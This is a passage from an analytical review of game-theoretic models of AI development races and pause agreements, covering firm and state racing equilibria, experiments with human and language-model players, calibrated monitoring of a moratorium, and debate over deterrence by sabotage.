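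If firm 1 has capability A₁ and firm 2 has A₂, firm 1 earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Its profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose two firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold, each earning 1 a year. Let r be 0.2, α − β be 0.1 and g be 0.5, and let the hazard above the threshold be constant at 0.08. If both firms pace, their profits grow by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year. Each firm's profits then have a present value of

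1 / (0.2 − 0.05) ≈ 6.7

If both race, profits grow at 0.1 a year but the hazard acts like an additional discount rate, so the present value is

1 / (0.2 − 0.1 + 0.08) ≈ 5.6

Both firms would rather pace together than race together. If the hazard is only 0.03, racing is worth 1/0.13, or about 7.7, and both would rather race. Racing and pacing are equally valuable at a hazard of 0.05.

A hazard of 0.03 still means a 26 per cent chance of disaster in ten years of racing. The firms accept it because the model counts a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to the rest of society. The comparison therefore shows what would suit the firms, and the public might prefer pacing at a much lower hazard.

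Knowing which path both firms prefer does not settle what each will do, since either may gain by acting differently from the other. Whether it would gain depends on α and β separately. If α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and the hazard is 0.08, and each firm must choose once and for all, the payoff function gives these values for a firm that starts level with its rival.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
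| **Firm paces** | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| **Firm races** | 7.7 | 5.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. But when firms can observe and respond to each other, a firm that abandons pacing can expect only 5.6, not 7.7, if its rival will immediately start racing too. That is less than the 6.7 it would get by continuing to pace, so pacing can be an equilibrium without outside enforcement.

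Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms' strategies depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, the hazard determines whether racing, pacing or both are equilibria. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a level start is not. If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same conditions apply to an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

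With the numbers above, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.10.

| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 26% | Racing only |
| 0.08 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 55% | Racing and pacing |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 70% | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the point at which each firm is indifferent between both racing and both pacing. A firm that starts level with its rival can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing forever, so it will never settle for pacing if pacing is worth less.

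The upper cutoff concerns a firm with a small lead whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing down to the speed of safety, the leader avoids the hazard until its rival catches up, but gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than this loss. When both firms slow down, each also suffers less damage from its rival's progress, so each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β).

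The difference between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the range in which both equilibria exist is wider when firms take more profit from each other. The set of equilibria can change even when the values of joint racing and joint pacing do not. If α were 0.12 and β 0.02, those values would still be 5.6 and 6.7, but the upper cutoff would fall to 0.06, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.08.

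In the middle region, the firms face an equilibrium selection problem, as in the stag hunt. Both may race even though both would prefer that they both pace, and neither can bring about the better outcome just by slowing down. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh that uses different parameters, a leader that paces until a determined rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The model can be used to calculate how much the firms would gain by coordinating, but whether they expect each other to pace depends on facts outside it.

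If the firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause and bear the hazard until safety catches up, and a long wait may not be worth it. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.08, both firms do better if they both race than if they both pause once they are more than about 0.8 units above the threshold. Because the threshold keeps rising too, firms that race from it take about a year and seven months to get that far above it, and safety would need just as long to close the gap during a pause. Two firms that would have paced from the start may therefore race if they try to coordinate too late.

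Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.04. A hazard of 0.03, at which pacing was impossible, is now in the middle region, and a hazard of 0.08 is now high enough to rule out universal racing. In this model, safety research both reduces the danger directly and changes the firms' incentives.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, rivals see a firm's new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay, so a firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before anyone responds. The paper's formula implies that firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 5.6 years if the hazard is 0.08, but only up to about eight months if it is 0.055. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.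 But racing remains an equilibrium in this extension whatever the delay, so revealing progress does not ensure that firms will pace.

Cooperation between firms is not always safe. When strategies can also depend on past behaviour, Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

The model's most doubtful assumptions are that both firms know exactly where the threshold is and that neither can affect how fast it rises. Actual companies disagree about how much capability current safety methods can handle. If one company puts the threshold higher than its rival does, it may believe it is pacing while its rival sees it as racing and responds by racing too. This could end the cooperation even if both companies wanted it to last.

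### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

In the May 2026 preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant areas. In their model, two states each decide once whether to pause or race. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. As in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the more capable state usually wins but can lose through bad luck.

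The main change Roussel and colleagues make to Armstrong and colleagues' model is to the payoff from a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues set it at 0, the same as defeat by the most hated rival. Roussel and colleagues set it at −C, measured in units of the value of winning safely, which can be far worse than any defeat.

One formal model of a race between two states distinguishes four strategic worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, there is one equilibrium where both race and another where both pause, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the lagging state races.

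If two states are equally capable, the winner's advantage is as large as possible, and luck plays little part in the race (an uncertainty parameter of 0.1), the formulas in the appendix give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. When C is 2, giving one state a capability lead of 0.2 changes the result from Trust to Subversion. The leader would pause even if its rival raced. The laggard would have only a 12 per cent chance of winning if both paused, but it could raise this to 38 per cent by racing while the leader paused, so it races.

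The case for a moratorium also relies on generous assumptions about pausing. The model assumes that if both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, and that this superintelligence is certain to be safe. A state that pauses while its rival races loses speed relative to that rival, but neither state loses anything if both pause. A real moratorium could delay the benefits of superintelligence for decades, and safety research might fail. Including either possibility in the model would make pausing less attractive.

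The threshold for a mutual pause also depends on the 15 per cent figure. If the risk were 5 per cent, equally capable states would need to put C at 2.9, rather than 1.6, before a mutual pause became an equilibrium.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states' perception of C is rising. They cite open letters, new government safety institutes and polls, including one from 2023 in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. This evidence shows concern, but it does not measure C, which represents how a government would weigh a loss of control against the benefit of beating its rival. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be made safely. Their affiliation is a reason to examine the choice of assumptions closely, though it does not affect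 the mathematics.

The table sets out which assumptions lead the four models to different advice.

| Model | Assumption that matters most | Advice that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams choose once, and the highest score always wins | Reduce enmity and the number of teams; secrecy can help when enmity is high |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck also affects who wins | Reveal capabilities unless small leads decide the race |
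| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms observe each other and respond | Make internal progress visible and speed up safety work |
| Roussel and colleagues | A catastrophe can be far worse than defeat | Build trust between states that already fear a catastrophe |

The models disagree less about openness than they seem to, because they consider different kinds of information. In the one-choice models, the information is about a rival's strength. A team receives it before deciding how many risks to take, and the rival cannot react afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the information is about whether a rival is keeping to the safe pace, and a firm that catches its rival racing can retaliate. An arrangement that let each side verify the other's conduct while learning little about its strength might work in both kinds of model, though none of the four papers analyses such an arrangement.

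### People and language models in the same race

All four models assume that players weigh risks correctly and choose the best reply to their rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examined how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, who played in pairs.

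Each player represented a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved it forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in every round. Players earned 2 points each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a player who won or tied could lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

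In an average race, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect about 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27 at 60 per cent and 7 at 90 per cent. Players who weighed these risks correctly would have had much more reason for caution at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. The frequency of Unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 per cent versions, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict Unsafe choices.

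The positive findings come from exploratory analysis. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. That would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 65 per cent.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again. Theory also gives reason to doubt a simple rule that laggards take more risks. In the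 model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader does not use a risky technology until it catches up.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players are more likely to copy strategies that earn more. It fitted participants' behaviour best when earnings had very little effect on copying. A player would then have a 55 per cent chance of copying a strategy that earned 20 points more, and a 50 per cent chance of copying one that earned the same. Payoff differences therefore explain little of what these participants did.

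The experiment supports the idea that players respond to each other's conduct, which is central to Fudenberg and Koh's model. It gives less support to the assumption that players adjust their precautions finely to the size of the risk. However, a reckless winner in the experiment lost only their own points, whereas in all four models a disaster harms everyone. People might be more careful, or expect more care from others, if one reckless player could ruin both.

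In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in the same game, comparing 60 runs from each with the records of 340 human players. People chose Unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

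A language model can choose Unsafe about as often as people do and still play differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. But Pham and colleagues found that the opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of human choices, and they found no strong predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. They also sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's runs followed three.

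In games with three to five players, instructions easily changed a model's behaviour. Without a description of its character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the researchers told it that it was an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 per cent) than when leading (63 per cent), the reverse of the earlier pattern.

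A language model can also choose a move without being able to work out its effects. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 per cent of the time. A plausible series of moves is therefore poor evidence of strategic reasoning until someone has checked that the model can work out what those moves would do. Larger models may not make the same mistakes, since the test covered only this one.

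In another test, the researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the game in different stories. When P meant Safe, the story changed how often the model chose Unsafe by as much as 34 percentage points, but when Q meant Safe, it made no difference. People in the focal point experiments used labels to coordinate. This model's sensitivity to the letters more likely reflects confusion than strategy, because it had also failed a test of whether it understood the game.

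## What does calibration add to an AI race model?

The race models discussed so far give conditions, such as how large a hazard must be before two firms will both go slowly. A government negotiating a pause would also want to know how long the agreement could last. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this with a calibrated model in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the main example, two countries plan to pause frontier AI development for 36 months, but they can sustain cooperation only until month 18.9.

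### From compute growth to month 18.9

The model covers a takeoff period. It begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 between these milestones. If K is a country's computing capacity and x is the share that goes to capability research, then

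dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F. It rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models help build their successors. Compute quadruples each year, but research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it only doubles. If half of all compute goes to capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and capability covers the second half of its scale in the last three months.

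A follower country starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from or copying the leader's work:

dF₂/dt = own research + δ(F₁ − F₂)

F₁ and F₂ are the capabilities of the leader and the follower, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy. It therefore needs longer to catch a leader that has stopped than the size of the lead suggests. If its own research adds a constant amount, a, each month and the gap is G, the catch-up time is

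ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose the follower is 6 units behind and moves 1 unit a month, 0.8 from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader halts, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the 6 it would take at a steady pace, because diffusion fades as the gap closes.

Now suppose both countries pause. The gap stays fixed, but both keep adding chips, so a follower that secretly resumes research later in the pause has more compute. If it resumes after one year, its own research would add 0.4 units a month, and after two years, 0.8. The formula then gives catch-up times of 8.2 and 5.2 months, close to the 8.6 and 5.7 months in Gan's full calibration. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own programme.

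The length of the window matters because each country is tempted to cheat. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one advances and the other does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month. The chance that it escapes them throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). If they discover it in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only the racing payoff of 1. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

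1 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, or equivalently m ≥ 0.383/w

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The m needed to deter cheating reaches that limit when the window w is 6.9 months, and exceeds it in any shorter window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, so the agreement is viable only until then.

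At the start of the pause, the necessary monitoring takes 0.86 from each country's payoff and leaves 1.64. By month 24 it would take 1.80 and leave only 0.70, so both countries would rather race.

Deterrence is a weak standard here, because it requires only that a country be indifferent between cheating and complying. The monitoring needed at the start of the pause would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time. Even the most monitoring that the countries would pay for would have less than a 50 per cent chance. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance would need monitoring that costs 5.2, more than three times the gain from cooperating. Racing also remains an equilibrium however much the countries monitor, as it does with hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

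Gan also calculates how the terms of the agreement affect the date. At double the monitoring cost, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months. They have only 12 at the start, so they can never sustain cooperation. At half the cost, they can sustain it until month 31.8, when the time left in the planned pause becomes shorter than the follower would need to catch up. The game does not apply after that, so the example ends there without deterrence having failed.

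If inspectors also verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, the date moves from month 18.9 to 25.5. In the takeoff model, this commitment cuts the risk of catastrophe under a completed 36-month pause by 32 per cent, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's assumed risk of 10 per cent. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and raises what countries will pay for monitoring.

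### Where the inputs come from

Gan warns that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of national capabilities or of catastrophe risk. The inputs have four origins.

| Origin | Main inputs |
|---|---|
| Judgements by the AI Futures Project | An 18-month takeoff; a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed and 40 per cent under a cap on risk; a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time for the follower |
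| Assumed | Compute that doubles every six months; the square root in the research equation; the tenfold rise in research productivity; how danger is spread over the takeoff |
| Fitted to reach the targets | The speed of research; the scale of the hazard; the yield of safety research; the follower's own research and its diffusion rate |
| Chosen for the agreement game | National payoffs; the monitoring cost; a 12-month window for answering a secret advance by the leader |

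The figures of 18 months, 75 per cent and 40 per cent come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The writers give them "for the sake of example", as figures that imagined risk assessors might reach, and say they are "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. They put the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimate that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted.

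Other informed people would choose different numbers. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 per cent if developers built AI as fast as they could. Gan also reports results for a 25 per cent risk.

The fitted numbers are no firmer than the judgements behind them. In the takeoff model, the hazard at each moment is

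[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Gan chose the yield of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the total risk from 75 to 40 per cent. That yield is 0.086116 a month, so a year of safety research multiplies later hazards by about 0.36.

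However, the AI Futures Project wrote "around 40%". If that means 35 to 45 per cent, the same procedure gives a yield of about 0.073 to 0.10. The figure was also for a system of risk caps, and Gan acknowledges that applying it to a pause is a modelling assumption. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calls the productivity of safety research "one number that nobody knows".

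The 75 and 40 per cent figures do not affect the date of month 18.9. For the agreement game, Gan assumed lower risks of 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. In the takeoff model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk. At that risk, a leader that restarted after discovering a breakout would recover strategic control worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, at an extra development cost of 0.6. It would do better to keep waiting, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower.

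Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. With these risks, Gan finds that the countries can sustain cooperation only from then until month 10.4. If the risk of a full-speed takeoff is 25 per cent instead of 75, they can sustain it only until month 0.1, because they gain less from avoiding a race. The headline date therefore does not apply at either the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent or 25 per cent.

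### A model with four numbers

A much smaller model shows how much of this apparatus an analyst needs to study the temptation to cheat. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with built-in processors that could prove to other states how their owners use them. In an appendix, two rival blocs have an agreement and each considers violating it secretly. Continued cooperation is worth 1 and winning the race is worth U. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise the first to defect wins with probability q. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither bloc gains by defecting if

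U × (1 − p) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie think it is reasonable to assume that U is at most 1.5 and p is at least 0.1. At those limits, cooperation is stable if q is below 0.74. If inspectors would detect a violation quickly and q is 0.6, defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, and both blocs keep the agreement. If a defector could build a long lead in secret and q is 0.8, defecting is worth 1.08, and the agreement collapses.

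Aarne and Petrie started their estimate of p from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised the figure because the survey answers allowed for the possibility that states would coordinate. They had no such evidence for U and chose 1.5 as a compromise. They say U would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, and near 1 for a state that cared little for further gains. If U is 2, even the quickly detected defector with q at 0.6 would have an expected payoff of 1.08.

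Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be defeated by other humans than destroyed by AI. With U at 1.5, p at 0.1 and q at 0.7, defecting is worth about 0.95 if defeat is worth nothing. If defeat is worth 0.3, defecting is worth 0.9 × (1.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.03, and the agreement fails.

The paper also mistakenly states that cooperation is stable for any q if p exceeds 1/U. The condition above actually implies a cut-off of 1 − 1/U. If U is 4, p is 0.3 and q is 0.9, the published cut-off implies stability, yet defecting is worth 2.52. Anyone can find the mistake by rearranging one line, which supports Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow's argument for stating assumptions mathematically.

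In Gan's example, a country cheats if its chance of escaping detection is above 68 per cent, which is close to Aarne and Petrie's 74 per cent chance of winning. Gan's larger model also explains why the chance of escaping changes over time. It derives that chance from the amount of monitoring and the length of the window, which shrinks as compute grows, whereas Aarne and Petrie treat q as a single number.

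### What survives a change of numbers

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in *Agreements Have a Clock* and keeps the others as in the main example.

| Changed assumption | Last month of sustainable cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The time to answer a secret advance by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
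| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress, instead of 81 | 2.5 |

The date depends heavily on how much the follower learns from the leader, which nobody has measured. The length of the takeoff, which forecasters argue about a great deal, hardly affects it. Gan inferred the diffusion share of 81 per cent from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. In the simplified version with constant research speeds, the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months for the lead implies a share from 94 to 58 per cent. Richardson's reaction terms posed the same difficulty, since a small error in them could turn a stable race into a runaway one, but no data exist to correct an error in the diffusion share.

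Some of the most important assumptions are qualitative. One, in the main version of the takeoff model, is that the danger from both countries ends when either completes its takeoff, for example because the winner intervenes to stop the other. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the follower instead continues to the end of its own takeoff, the same pause leaves a 79 per cent risk.

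Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the pause ends on schedule, and the leader still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, at month 39.6. If only the final milestone matters, the follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating.

The shrinking window does not depend on any of these figures. Gan proves that if the follower can do some research of its own and its compute keeps growing, its catch-up time falls continually towards zero while the visible gap between the countries stays the same. Inspectors who track only the capabilities of each side's best model would miss the change.

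The proof also shows that the catch-up time would stay constant if the agreement froze each country's compute as well as its research. Even with growing compute, the agreement could last if monitoring became cheap enough to offset the shorter catch-up time.

Others have described similar dangers without equations. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could pile up like "dry tinder" during an international pause and lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement ended. Aarne and Petrie call the same stock a "compute overhang". Gan's equations can be used to calculate how the danger depends on the follower's sources of progress. In the model, rivals also have less time to respond when they are more similar. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

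### Are explicit numbers worth having?

Modellers argue that explicit numbers are useful even when they are probably wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, grants that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks it is still valuable to work through specific hypotheses in detail, even if each one is unlikely. Others can then see which assumption to dispute. The AI Futures Project's rebuilt forecasting model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did. The group could attribute much of the difference to its lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point.

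Gan's calibration reveals one such disagreement. The AI Futures Project considers a cap on each company's monthly risk the best form of regulation if done well, because it slows development late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest. It considers fixed shares of compute a cruder tool. Gan finds that fixed shares work better when the follower is racing. A monthly cap on the leader raises the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slows down late and the follower catches up when both have highly capable systems. A rule that gives 70 per cent of compute to customers, 25 per cent to safety and 5 per cent to capability research lowers the risk to 41 per cent.

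If the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes, the percentages change to 99 for the cap and 86 for the fixed shares, but the fixed shares still do better. The AI Futures Project could reply that it would relax the cap if China accelerated, whereas Gan's cap stays in place. The disagreement is then about whether the cap responds to China's pace, which would have been hard to identify in a verbal debate about whether slowing down is wise.

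Calibration can also show that a set of assumptions is inconsistent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adjusts how strongly companies respond to a commercial prize until three racing companies would each put half their compute into capability research. No value produces this result if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The AI Futures Project, the source for the calibration, gives median takeoff forecasts of 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails for the lower part of that range.

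The main objection is that decimals suggest knowledge that nobody has. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes this objection more generally and urges readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". Gan's tables let readers do this, and the notes repeatedly say that the dates are conditional on the inputs. But "month 18.9" is much easier to quote than its conditions. A reader could also misapply the figure to the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause between the United States and China, which Gan names as an agreement that must pass this test. That pause would begin when AI reached the level of top human experts, whereas Gan's example begins at the Automated Coder.

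Modellers can reduce this false precision by asking how large an unknown number would have to be for a policy to work, instead of guessing its value. Gan does this for a regulator who promises to cap monthly risk and to delay the takeoff by no more than 12 months. Without safety research, the final model of the takeoff would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Even with all compute devoted to safety, this would take 17.2 months at the fitted productivity. The regulator has 30 months, made up of 18 for a full-speed takeoff and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the fitted value, the regulator cannot keep both promises. Safety researchers could at least debate whether their work is likely to be that productive, although the threshold still depends on a value fitted to the imagined assessors'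 40 per cent.

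## What has informal strategic reasoning given AI governance?

Schelling's ideas have reached AI policy mainly through essays and proposals that argue from Cold War cases and contain few numbers. The most prominent of these proposals applies nuclear deterrence to AI development.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. Their premise is that the first state to build superintelligence might dominate all the others, including nuclear powers. A rival that expects this will prefer to sabotage the project, even at some risk of war. It could begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, with physical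 attacks on data centres as a last resort. The leading state can foresee the sabotage, so it has a reason not to try for dominance.

The argument resembles Schelling's account of brinkmanship. Few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a data centre, but a threat of a smaller attack that might lead to war is easier to believe.

A short calculation shows what the threat requires. Suppose a state believes with probability p that its rival's project will end in its own subjugation, which it counts as a loss of D. An act of sabotage stops the project with probability s and starts a war with probability w, and the war costs W. Sabotage is worthwhile if

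p × s × D > w × W

If D is 50, W is 100, p and s are both 0.5, and w is 0.1, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 12.5 and causes an expected loss of 10, so the threat is credible. If s is only 0.3, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 7.5, so the threat is not credible. These numbers are invented, but most of the debate about MAIM has been about p, s and w.

The value of p depends on what a rival can see and what it will tolerate. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that AI lacks four of them (clear red lines, visible attacks, certain attribution and a shared understanding of the rules) and consider the other three doubtful. A state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, which Schelling discussed as "salami tactics" in *Arms and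 Influence*.

A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay proposes a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Such a project would probably take months, so a rival would have time to notice and disrupt it. This line is more precise than a rule against "dangerous AI", but developers may approach it gradually. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI coding agents are already so important to AI engineering that the early stages of this process have arguably begun. Rivals could disagree about how much human involvement keeps a project from crossing the line, just as they could about what counts as a small nuclear weapon.

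AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate how hard it is to watch a rival's progress. Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold for an attack in a given year, and intelligence agencies detect 80 per cent of crossings but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about 30 per cent of alarms would then be correct (0.04/0.135), so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that had not crossed the threshold.

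The chance that sabotage works, s, is equally uncertain. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that any plan of this kind assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and that interrupting it would prevent the development of smarter systems. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could rebuild destroyed data centres, move training elsewhere or put it underground.

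Security is a further difficulty because projects would need enough to keep their systems from terrorists, but not so much that rival states could no longer observe and sabotage them (Barnett and Scher 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). Barnett and Scher think current training, which uses many thousands of advanced chips, is probably visible and vulnerable enough, but warn that this could change. They compare four scenarios and rate the risk of war as high in two of them, a world of threatened sabotage and an American race for dominance.

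The value of w is the chance of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review suggested the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. But they argue that better defences could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, and that states would then have only missile attacks to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable.

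Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They allow that it might if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very fast, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to the objection that governments may lack the foresight to act. They argue that national security officials will understand what is at stake. They add that if AI systems designed their successors with little human oversight, the result might be beyond any state's control, so even allies would feel threatened. This second reason to intervene would increase the expected loss on the left of the inequality, but only if leaders believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many of them to dismiss superintelligence as science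 fiction until they see evidence of it.

MAIM reached the US government as a proposal. CAIS AF, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, organized its response to the consultation on the government's AI Action Plan around deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

Later formal work supports the critics' doubts about the nuclear comparison. In a model of a race to human-level AI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal with probability π. If it fails, the attacker suffers retaliation that costs D, and the strike itself costs I. Striking is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds

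[I + (1 − π)D] / π

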